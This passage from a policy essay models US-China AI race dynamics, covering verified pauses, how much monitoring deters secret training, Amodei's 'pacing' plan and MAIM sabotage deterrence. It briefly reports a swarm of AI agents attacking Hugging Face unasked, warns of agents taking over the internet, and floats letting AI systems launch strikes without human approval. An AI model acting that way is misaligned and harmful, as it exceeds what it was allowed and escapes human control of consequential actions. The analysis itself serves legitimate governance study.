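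With these settings, Subversion holds when the cost of uncontrolled AI is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Below that range the leader races too, and above it the laggard also pauses. Inspection would not help there, because the leader already knows that the laggard is racing and pauses anyway. A bargain might help, because the laggard's racing lowers the leader's payoff by 0.37 and raises the laggard's by only 0.09. If the leader could credibly promise to share enough of the benefits to lower the winner's advantage from 1 to about 0.65, the laggard would pause as well.

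A laggard that races may only want to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety waits for the follower to catch up, and then both slow down. If the follower will never slow down, the leader that waits gains only a brief period of safety and loses its lead. In one of their examples, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it waits for such a rival and 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is small, but whether a leader waits can depend on whether it thinks the laggard wants parity or supremacy.

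In Roussel and colleagues' account, the leader can pause because it loses so little ground by doing so. If a long halt lost it more ground than its lead, it would usually lose to a laggard that kept racing, and it would have less reason to stay paused.

The mutual pause in Roussel and colleagues' model also differs from Katzke and Futerman's. One state eventually wins even if both pause, so the loser is still subordinated. Two equal states that considered defeat as bad as catastrophe would therefore race. Katzke and Futerman have in mind an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence and nobody is dominated. States with the same fears would prefer that agreement to a race. A government's willingness to pause may thus depend as much on what it expects to happen afterwards as on how dangerous it thinks AI is.

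Roussel and colleagues write that the strategic space for a moratorium "currently appears limited" and that competition still dominates relations between the powers. They believe this is beginning to change as concern about losing control spreads among experts, officials and the public.

### What could keep frightened states racing

Governments act on the danger they perceive. If c is really 4 but officials in both countries put it at 1, both will race. Roussel and colleagues accept this but reply that perceived risk has risen since 2023. That is encouraging for supporters of a pause only if perceived risk keeps rising among decision-makers in both countries.

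The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose the United States puts c at 4 and China puts it at 2. Both would prefer a joint pause, but the United States would need to be 40% confident that its rival would comply, and China would need to be 80% confident, so inspections that satisfied Washington might not satisfy Beijing. Each government must also guess what the other believes. If the United States thinks there is a 30% chance that Chinese leaders put c too low to want a pause, its confidence in Chinese compliance cannot exceed 70%.

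Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation requires common knowledge of the danger, with each government aware that the other sees it too. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They suggest that two states that had shown they were rational could trust each other, and that inspections might be needed mainly to establish trust at the start. But a rational government that underestimates the danger will still race, so it is not enough for a state to show that it is rational.

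Even if both governments see the danger clearly, a mutual race remains an equilibrium. The seriousness of this obstacle depends on the confidence threshold. A government with no idea what its rival will do might put the chance that the rival pauses at 50%. In Abraham and colleagues' example, that government would pause if c were above 3.2 and race if c were below 3.2.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a rival's choice is not fixed, and that a state that accelerates may convince its rival to race and so cause the race it feared. In July 2025 they argued that no race to AGI had yet begun, citing low government investment in frontier systems, the movement of staff between laboratories and countries, and the open release of many leading models. That evidence is now dated, and American officials speak as though the race is well under way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also decline to say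 what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever it does, which is the case advocates of racing have in mind.

A government may also believe that it can control an AI system that its rival could not. Suppose that American officials put the danger from their own programme at 1 and from a Chinese programme at 4. If China paused, they would still accelerate, because the reward of 1.6 exceeds the danger of 1. If China raced, they would want to finish first so that their safer system replaced a more dangerous one. Racing would again be their dominant choice, even though they feared uncontrolled AI. Chinese officials could reason in the same way about the United States.

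*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) disputes the claim that a state sure of victory might prefer a race, arguing that a winner who hurries faces the same risk of losing control as anyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if AI began to improve itself rapidly, the leader would find it harder to control its own systems. These are good reasons to fear haste, but they do not show that every developer would be equally careless, and a state with a long lead might not need to hurry.

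Katzke and Futerman's argument about war is harder for such a state to dismiss. A rival worried about domination has more to fear from a superintelligence that obeys the American government than from a project it expects to fail. The more convincingly the United States showed that it could control the system, the more reason its rival would have to attack before the system was finished.

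## The view that a pause holds only if cheating is caught in time

On this view, hidden training is the main obstacle to a pause, even when both governments want one, because it lets a state break the agreement and keep the reward.

A secret advance benefits a state only if its rival fails to detect and respond to it in time. To be deterred, a state tempted to cheat must also expect that response. Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, writing about Cold War arms treaties, that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains.

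Plan A, which the non-profit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, stop AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. On this view, the agreement would hold only if cheating were caught in time. Gan built a game to find out what would make such an agreement last.

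### What each outcome is worth

The game has a leader and a follower. At a public review date, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret.

Each state places a value Y on survival, regardless of who has strategic control, and an extra value Z on having that control. If both make the same choice, each expects half the control. A catastrophe destroys both values. Its probability is p₀ if neither state advances, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do. Developing stronger AI carries a penalty k, and holding back carries a penalty h. Gan sets Y = 1, Z = 4, k = 0.8, h = 0.2, p₀ = 10%, p₁ = 20% and p₂ = 40%.

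| Outcome for a state | Payoff | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| Sole advance | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − k | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Mutual pause | (1 − p₀)(Y + Z/2) − h | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Mutual race | (1 − p₂)(Y + Z/2) − k | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| Sole pause | (1 − p₁)Y − h | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

These payoffs are assumptions. Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and does not offer the risks as estimates. The results below therefore show how the parts of an agreement depend on one another, and their dates are not forecasts.

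The payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets 2.5 from a mutual pause and 1.0 from a mutual race. Lower risk accounts for 0.9 of the difference and lower spending for 0.6. But without detection, a state that signs and then cheats while the other pauses gets 3.2, so both race.

### How a one-in-three chance of detection can deter

If a state secretly advances while its rival complies, it gains 0.7 over complying as long as the rival does not find out in time. If the rival does find out in time, it resumes development, and the cheating state ends up in a mutual race, 1.5 worse off than if it had complied. Because the possible loss is more than twice the possible gain, a chance of timely detection above about 32%, or 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5), is enough to deter cheating.

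To connect this chance with time, Gan assumes that inspectors discover a secret programme at random, at an average rate of m discoveries per month. Over a response window of w months, the chance that they discover nothing is e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

This simplifies to e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5 ÷ 2.2. Taking logarithms gives the lowest monitoring rate that deters:

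m ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w.

In Gan's example the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to overtake a leader that stood still. The leader therefore has 12 months to respond, and the monitoring rate must be at least 0.0319 discoveries per month. At that rate, inspectors would take an average of 31 months to find a secret programme. Inspectors can still deter a breakout that needs only 12 months because they might find it early, and the follower would lose a lot if they did.

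A follower that tried anyway would still have a 68% chance of succeeding and gaining 0.7, and a 32% chance of failing and losing 1.5. The expected gain and loss are almost equal.

The result depends on how much the cheating state values the pause. If a mutual pause were worth only 1.2 to it, it would lose just 0.2 by getting caught, and the chance of timely detection would have to be at least 91% to deter cheating. Iklé had doubted that restoring the pre-treaty military situation would deter much. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, quotes his summary of the cheater's reasoning: "heads you lose, tails we're even". That reasoning fits a state that signed only to cheat, but a state that wanted the pause loses something when the race resumes.

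Ikle favoured penalties that would leave the cheater worse off than if there had been no treaty. If the penalty lowered a caught cheater's payoff from 1.0 to 0 in Gan's example, a 22% chance of timely detection would deter cheating. But Ikle warned that the other side would have to spend more on defence and risk a more intense military competition.

### What the states would pay for monitoring

In Gan's example, monitoring at a rate of m discoveries per month lowers each state's payoff from a pause by 27m. Before this reduction, a pause is worth 1.5 more to each state than a race. Neither will therefore accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.0556 discoveries per month, because it would then do better to race.

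An agreement is possible only if the monitoring rate needed to deter cheating is no higher than the highest rate both states will accept. At the start of the pause, the rate needed is 0.0319, which is below that limit. Monitoring at this rate reduces each state's payoff by 0.86, more than half of what it gains from the pause, and leaves it with 1.64. The two rates are equal when the response window is 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the burden of monitoring enough to deter cheating would outweigh the gain from the pause.

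Cheaper monitoring relaxes the second limit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that near-term research and government policy could reduce both the cost of verification and the security concerns it raises. Gan's price for monitoring covers only resources, not the danger of revealing military secrets to inspectors, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman blame for the rarity of arms control.

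Even an agreement that satisfies both limits can fail, because a mutual race is still an equilibrium after both states sign. If the United States complied and China cheated, the United States would have a 32% chance of ending up in a race and a 68% chance of being left behind, for an average payoff of 0.73 before monitoring costs. With those costs included, the United States would need to be at least 64% confident that China would comply for signing and complying to be better than refusing to sign.

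### Why a government may demand more than deterrence

The 32% figure holds only if each government knows how much the other would gain by cheating. In practice, each has to guess. If Chinese leaders valued a sole advance at 5 rather than 3.2, deterring them would take a 62.5% chance of timely detection, and the monitoring would cost more than either side would pay. In Gan's example, any value above about 3.9 rules out a voluntary agreement.

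Leaders can also misjudge their chances, or lose control of a security service that wants to cheat. A government worried about this will care how often a breakout would succeed as well as whether a rational rival would try one. To hold the chance of success to 10%, inspectors would need a discovery rate of 0.192 per month, six times the rate needed for deterrence. At the baseline price, that would cost each state 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. If both states spent their whole gain on monitoring at that price, they would catch only 49% of breakouts in time. The price would have to fall from 27 to below 8 before both would accept a pause with the 10% limit.

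American governments have changed their minds about how much verification is enough. In the 1970s they asked for "adequate" verification of arms treaties with the Soviet Union. The Reagan administration replaced this with a stricter test, "effective" verification, which emphasized inspections inside the other country more, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*. A government that applied a strict test to an AI pause might reject monitoring that would deter its rival from cheating.

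### Why the response window shrinks

Both countries keep installing chips during a pause, so the later a state starts cheating, the more compute it has to cheat with. It therefore needs less time to overtake the other, even though the visible gap between their models has not changed.

In Gan's calibration, quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research at a given level of capability. After two years of doubling its compute every six months, a secret programme would have 16 times as much and its own research would run four times as fast. The time the follower needs to overtake the leader falls from 12 months to 5.74. It falls by less than a factor of four because the follower at first makes most of its progress by learning from the leader's existing methods, which extra compute does not speed up.

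The table shows how much more it takes to deter the follower as the window shrinks. Both states will accept the pause only if the last column is at least 1.0, the value of a mutual race.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
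| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both states would rather race than pay for the inspections. A detection standard that was good enough at the start can fail even sooner. If the treaty required detection within a year and the follower began cheating at month 12, inspectors could discover the cheating ten months later and still meet the standard, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before the discovery.

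The price of monitoring strongly affects how long the agreement lasts. If it halves, a window of 3.45 months is enough, and both states will keep paying for monitoring through month 31.8. By then so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could overtake. If the price doubles, the window would have to be 13.79 months, which is longer than the window available even on the first day, so no agreement is possible. If compute doubles every three months rather than six, support ends at month 10.9.

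Losing secrecy has a similar effect to a higher price for monitoring. If admitting inspectors harmed each state's security by a fixed 0.5, only 1.0 of the gain would be left to cover monitoring. The window would then have to be at least 10.3 months, and support would end just before month 6.

Joint safety research would make the agreement last longer. Gan considers a treaty that requires both countries to do the same amount of this research, with verification. If the research lowered the risk of catastrophe during the pause from 10% to 6.8%, the pause would be worth 2.6 instead of 2.5. Cheating would then be less tempting, and each state would give up more to prevent it. Support would last until month 25.5, provided that checking the safety research was not too burdensome.

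These dates depend on what counts as too late. Gan assumes that the leader loses its position once the follower overtakes it during the freeze. But in the same example, a leader that did nothing for the full 36 months and then restarted would pass the follower again, because at the same date and level of capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. A secret advance is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead to gain something lasting. If the only thing that mattered was reaching the final milestone first, the leader would have much less to fear.

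The essay *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, reaches a more alarming conclusion about compute, which is that detecting cheating within a few days might be too late. Under Plan A, total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the pause could then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Developers would also have a stock of published but forbidden algorithms that a cheating state could start using at once.

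The essay proposes stopping the growth of compute instead, by banning new data centres and chip factories, and letting capability rise slowly through better software. This would remove the cause of Gan's shrinking window. Forethought also favours starting this way because a government can add chips later more easily than it can persuade anyone to destroy them. However, it acknowledges that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that large models whose reasoning people can read may be safer than smaller, more opaque ones.

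### Why close rivals have less time

A lead gives a state time to respond to cheating, because its rival must catch up before it can get ahead. How much time depends partly on how the rival makes progress. A rival that relies on copying the leader's methods slows down as it catches up, because it has less left to copy. One that relies on its own research avoids this slowdown and speeds up as its compute grows.

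In Gan's example, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from copying. If that share falls to 41% and its own research makes up the difference, it can overtake the leader in 7.6 months rather than 12, and support for the pause ends at month 2.5. A follower that copies nothing but is still six months behind can overtake in six months, and no agreement is possible at the baseline price. If it also has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the original example. Halving the price would allow an agreement to begin even in this case.

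Bessent estimates the American lead at three to six months, which may be too short for a pause to begin. The lead would have to be at least 4.9 months against a follower that copies nothing and has a quarter of the leader's compute, and at least 7.3 months against one with half the leader's compute.

If the two states have equally capable models, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately. Monitoring cannot prevent that, so an agreement can work only if a small lead does little harm. Suppose a state can do nothing decisive until its lead reaches a certain size, measured in the months of full-speed work needed to build it. If that lead takes six months to build, the pause cannot begin. If it takes 12, support for the pause lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. Two equal powers that disagree about how much a small lead is worth will therefore also disagree about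 whether a pause is safe.

How long support lasts also depends on the share of control each side expects from a mutual race. If the leader would win 55% instead of half, support ends at month 10.8. The follower then has more reason to cheat, because its smaller share makes both a pause and a race worth less to it but leaves the reward for a successful breakout unchanged. If the leader would win only 45%, support lasts until month 25.7.

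### Whether the other state would really resume the race

A rival's threat to resume development deters cheating only if the rival would carry it out. A state that discovers a secret advance can resume its own development and get the value of a mutual race, or stay paused and get the value of pausing alone. In Gan's baseline, it gets 1.0 by resuming and 0.6 by staying paused, so the threat is credible.

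If the risk of catastrophe in a mutual race is 60% instead of 40%, with the other numbers unchanged, the mutual race is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.8, or 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 from a sole pause. The game is then Chicken instead of a prisoner's dilemma. A state that discovers cheating does better to stay paused, and the cheater knows this, so even perfect detection would not deter cheating. In this example, the threat to resume racing stops being credible once the risk in a mutual race exceeds about 53%.

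Greater danger does not always have this effect. As in RAND's model, the effect depends on whether the first racer or the second adds most of the danger.

| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Sole advance | Mutual pause | Mutual race | Sole pause | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 60% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Chicken |
| 50% | 60% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Trust dilemma |

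The last row is the case Katzke and Futerman have in mind, where a pause does not need a threat to support it. In the middle row, each state fears a two-sided race more than being left behind, but thinks it could probably manage a secret programme of its own. This fear makes a pause easier to exploit.

Gan finds a similar problem after replacing the assumed risks with those from a simulation. Racing from the start carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, so the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and after 6.1 months the threat to race becomes credible. At the baseline price, the agreement is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the first day. But a pause prevents less harm, so the states will pay less for monitoring,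 and the agreement is supportable only until month 0.1.

Politics can also weaken the threat. According to Roberts, Ikle expected that an injured government might hesitate because it did not want to jeopardise other long-term policies. With AI, a government might have spent years telling its public that a race would be catastrophic, and would then have to announce that it was joining one.

Plan A relies on the stronger threat of destroying the cheater's compute. Each country would put nearly all its data centres within the other's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If either country cheated, the other would stop the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres.

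Forethought doubts that either country would destroy the other's data centres in response to cheating. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could race with its data centres intact. Striking would bring certain and immediate economic losses, and even greater ones if the strikes had to include chip factories and robots. It might also fail to win China the race, since the United States could have copied its improved models elsewhere. One possible fix in the essay is to let highly reliable AI systems launch the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but it would also make a mistaken report of cheating far more dangerous.

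### False alarms

Gan assumes that every finding of cheating is correct and that both sides know it. Real inspectors might mistake permitted work for a forbidden training run, or receive forged evidence. The possibility of error gives a government a reason not to act on inspectors' reports, which weakens deterrence.

A government with Gan's baseline payoffs that receives a report of cheating can resume openly or stay paused. If it resumes, a race follows and its payoff is 1.0. If it stays paused, its payoff is 0.6 if the report is true and 2.5 if the report is false. Resuming is the better choice only if the government is at least 79% sure that the report is true.

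It may be hard to reach that level of confidence. Suppose the government thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance its rival was cheating. Suppose also that inspectors catch 32% of secret programmes in time and wrongly accuse 5% of honest states. A report of cheating would then be true only 42% of the time, and the government would do better to ignore it. Knowing this, its rival could cheat. The problem gets worse as deterrence improves. If nobody ever cheated, every report would be false, and a government that understood this would never respond.

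A government could instead promise to respond to every report, but false alarms would end pauses that neither state had broken. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a false alarm ends the pause, whether or not either state is cheating. The expected gain from a pause falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so both states will pay less for monitoring. They then need a response window of 8.6 months, and support ends at about month 12 instead of month 18.9.

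States also disagree about evidence for political reasons. In the Yellow Rain affair, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to build support for the charge, and Roberts writes that many friendly governments concluded that they could not trust the United States to keep its evidence straight. He adds that some governments find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it. A state accused of secret training could exploit both this distrust and this reluctance to act while it continued its programme.

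Stronger evidence would help, but gathering it takes time. In Gan's example, support ends at month 18.9 with no delay between a discovery and the response, at month 14.8 with a one-month delay, and at month 10.9 with a two-month delay.

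## The view that a lead or a threat of sabotage works better than a treaty

A government that doubts it would catch cheating in time may prefer a strategy that doesn't rely on its rival keeping a promise. The United States could stay ahead of China and use part of its lead to develop AI more slowly and safely. Alternatively, each state could threaten to disable any AI project that would let its rival dominate it.

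### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has begun to help build its own successors, which he thinks has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet.

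He proposes "pacing" rather than a pause, meaning that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, while outside evaluators confirm that they have. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei asks every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check training as well as finished models. Anthropic has committed to this, and he wants governments to require it of the others. He also asks companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though legal obstacles mean they would sometimes need government help to do so. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026)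 discusses a sequel in which Amodei sets out principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

He wants Washington to take measures to hold China back. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists refusing to sell China advanced chips, cracking down on smuggling, and acting against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds limits on chipmaking equipment and stronger protection against model theft.

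In the last part of the Anthropic CEO's plan, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". But the earlier steps do not depend on that cooperation, and he thinks governments are unlikely to agree on the pace of development, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

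Until such an agreement exists, democracies can slow down only by using up some of their lead. Amodei wants that lead to be "as large as possible" to give them breathing room, TechRadar reports, and he accepts that its size limits how far they can slow, according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. Anthropic had argued in May 2026 that democracies already held a substantial lead in compute and that their main task was not to squander it. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" would come if China chose not to slow too, according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*.

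### How much time a lead buys

In Gan's example, a leader with a six-month lead that halts alone stays ahead for 12 months, because the follower at first gets 81% of its progress from copying. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks.

A simpler version, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, shows why it takes so long. If G is the gap when the leader halts, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, the follower catches up after

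(1 ÷ δ) × ln(1 + δG ÷ a) months.

If the leader is six months ahead and the follower takes 12 months to catch up, the follower at first closes about 17% of the original gap per month, 13 percentage points through copying and 3 to 4 through its own research. It closes the first half of the gap in under four months. The second half takes more than eight because there is less and less left to copy, until the follower relies on its own research alone.

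The 12-month catch-up is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much of the follower's progress would have to come from copying for the two figures to be consistent. In the simpler version, that share would have to be 94% if the lead were four months and 58% if it were eight, but nobody has measured the real share.

If copying supplies about 80% of China's progress, a US lead of the size Bessent estimated would allow a halt of 6 to 12 months. At best, that would reach the low end of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

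A leader that slows down without halting can stay ahead for longer. A follower that catches up has nothing left to copy, so it cannot overtake as long as the leader advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research. In Gan's example, the follower's own research is so slow that the leader can stay ahead with less than 1% of its compute in capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. Getting from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field would then take about 47 months instead of 18. But by the end the leader would have almost no lead left, and so almost no time to respond to a surprise.

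### When slowing down adds danger

A leader that slows down lowers the risk from its own models but gives the follower more time to cause a disaster. Gan compares several policies for the leader while the follower races. The figures below are probabilities of catastrophe before AI surpasses human scientists in every field. They start from an assumed 75% for a leader racing without a rival. Gan treats that number as the upper end of a range, so the differences between rows matter more than the levels.

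| Leader's policy | Total risk | Caused by leader | Caused by follower | Total risk if the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
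| Full speed, 25% of compute for safety | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| Limit on monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Research only with older models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

The second row supports Amodei's view. A leader that pauses alone for 12 months and works on safety cuts the total risk from 80% to 29%, and a mutual pause of the same length would cut it only slightly further, to 27%. A treaty mainly helps by allowing a longer pause. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, but a leader that paused alone for that long would fall behind halfway through.

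The last two policies backfire. The limit on monthly risk slows development just enough to keep each month's risk below a ceiling. The other rule makes researchers use a model from some months earlier, so that AI speeds up AI research less. Without a follower, these rules would lower the leader's risk from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively. But both cause most of their delay late, when models are most capable and each month is most dangerous. The follower, which obeys neither rule, catches up then, leaving the world with two highly dangerous programmes.

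Parts of Amodei's plan might have the same effect. Evaluators who held models back until they were safe would probably cause the longest delays when models were hardest to make safe, and a speed limit on self-improvement would also matter most near the end. Gan did not model Amodei's plan, and its effect would depend on the details. Still, these results favour slowing down early or giving safety a larger share of compute from the start. Giving safety more compute cuts the risk to 57% without slowing the leader, because the extra compute is diverted from customers.

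In every column but the last, the danger from both programmes is assumed to end when the first country finishes, perhaps because the winner stops the other. Without that assumption, the risk after a 12-month pause by the leader is 94%, barely lower than in a race. Most of the benefit of keeping a lead therefore depends on what the leader does to the follower at the end, and the follower may act before it learns what that will be.

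### Making the lead longer

Amodei's demands on chips and copying correspond to the two ways the follower advances. In Gan's example, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what chip controls target, lengthens its catch-up time by 1.3 months. Halving the rate of copying lengthens it by 2.9 months. If the leader uses all of the extra time to pause, the total risk falls from 29% to 24% in the first case and to 18% in the second. Better security at American laboratories might therefore give the leader more time than tighter limits on chips, though Gan does not model what either would cost.

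These gains depend on the follower not adapting. NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington was open to selling, to develop its own industry. If restrictions led China to do its own research instead of copying, they would shorten the time the lead provides.

China may also refuse to cooperate with a plan designed to keep it behind. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", KPBS reports. Some writers see a lead as a means of getting a treaty. Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that Beijing will never agree to a deal that makes its second place permanent, and that the United States should threaten to throttle China's progress to obtain a mutual one. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* summarises a similar plan from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, to extend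 the lead to gain time and leverage. The institute's own report also recommends that Washington use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the United States should lead in, how large the lead must be and how long it must last. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

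### Deterrence by sabotage

One answer is that China would attack the project before it succeeded. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a system of deterrence on that expectation. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They call the system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

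AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that builds superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and every state's security if it loses control. Its rivals lose either way, so they have reason to stop the project before it finishes, and they can threaten to sabotage it. If the state believes the threat, it will not try to build superintelligence.

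Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a state could escalate from spying to covert sabotage and then to open attack. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armed forces want many of the capabilities that would trigger one and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They argue that fear of sabotage can restrain a state that would break a promise to pause.

If deterrence works, both states keep developing ordinary AI but neither tries to gain dominance. This restraint is narrower than a pause, and states might find it easier to accept. Like a treaty with inspections, deterrence also changes the prisoner's dilemma by making a state less likely to succeed if it advances alone.

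Gan's payoffs from the agreement game can illustrate how often sabotage would have to succeed to deter a bid. If sabotage left a state as badly off as a mutual race, its rival would have to stop at least 32% of bids in time, the same share that inspectors would have to catch under a treaty. But under MAIM the rival must detect the bid, decide to attack and succeed. If it attacks every bid it detects and half of its attacks work, it must detect 64% of bids. If it attacks only half of the bids it detects, even perfect detection would stop only 25% of them, which is too few to deter a bid.

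### Whether a state would carry out the threat

A state that discovers a rival's bid for dominance can race instead of attacking, and racing may look safer. Suppose that successful sabotage would restore mutual restraint, worth 2.5, that a failed or mistaken attack would start a war, worth minus 5, and that racing is worth 1.0. The state should then attack only if it thinks the chance of success is at least 80%. A government that was 90% sure of its intelligence and 85% sure that the attack would work would put that chance at about 77%, and would race. Forethought's doubts about the mutual destruction of data centres under Plan A are based on a similar comparison.

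Supporters of MAIM assume higher stakes. If losing the race threatened a state's survival, so that racing and waiting were each as bad as war, any chance of successful sabotage would justify an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a response to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage. They say that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn that impulse into a system of deterrence.

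This is a good reply to the charge that MAIM creates a new danger of war. Katzke and Futerman expect preventive attacks too, and under MAIM states would at least know where the danger lies. But the reply is weaker on timing. Early in a project, a rival can't be sure that the project threatens its survival, so an attack is hard to justify. Once the threat is obvious, the project may be close to finished, or the state running it may have copied its models to other sites.

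The comparison with nuclear weapons fails for the same reason. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, using forces built to survive it. Under MAIM, a state has to act before a rival's project succeeds, based on its own judgement of what that project will become. If it fails to notice a successful bid for dominance, it may have nothing left to retaliate with.

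Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give deterrence a smaller role, as a possible and carefully designed addition to international cooperation, which they see as the main alternative to racing. They also question whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the loser. If they are right, a state has less to gain from a decisive lead, but its rival also has less reason to risk war to prevent one, which makes a threat of sabotage less believable.

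According to Gan, they also note that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary. A state could make its project harder to disable by spreading its compute over more sites, protecting it better, or finding software that reaches the same capability with fewer chips. It could do all of these for ordinary reasons, such as reliability and cost, and its rival might still see them as preparations for a bid for dominance.

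### What each course still requires a state to see

None of these courses lets a state ignore what its rival is doing, but they require it to know different things.

| Course | What a state must know | If it underestimates its rival | If it overestimates its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified pause | Whether the rival is still advancing | The rival overtakes it during the pause | It ends a pause that was working |
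| Keeping a lead | How soon the rival could catch up | The rival overtakes it as it slows down | It gives up time for safety |
| Threat of sabotage | Whether the rival is close to a decisive advantage | The rival completes its bid | It attacks a project that posed no such threat |

Keeping a lead requires less information about the rival than a treaty or a threat of sabotage does. The leader can assume that its rival is racing, so it does not have to prove a breach, and if it overestimates the rival's progress, it can slow down later. A rough estimate of that progress would be enough if the lead were several years, but an error of a few months could use up a lead of three to six months.

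The leader also has to measure its rival's compute and reliance on copying, which affect how soon the rival could catch up but can't be seen from its published models. Chinese companies can rent some of America's best chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, NDTV reports, so a count of the chips in China would miss part of their compute. A government that overestimated copying and so expected 12 months before its rival caught up might have only seven or eight.

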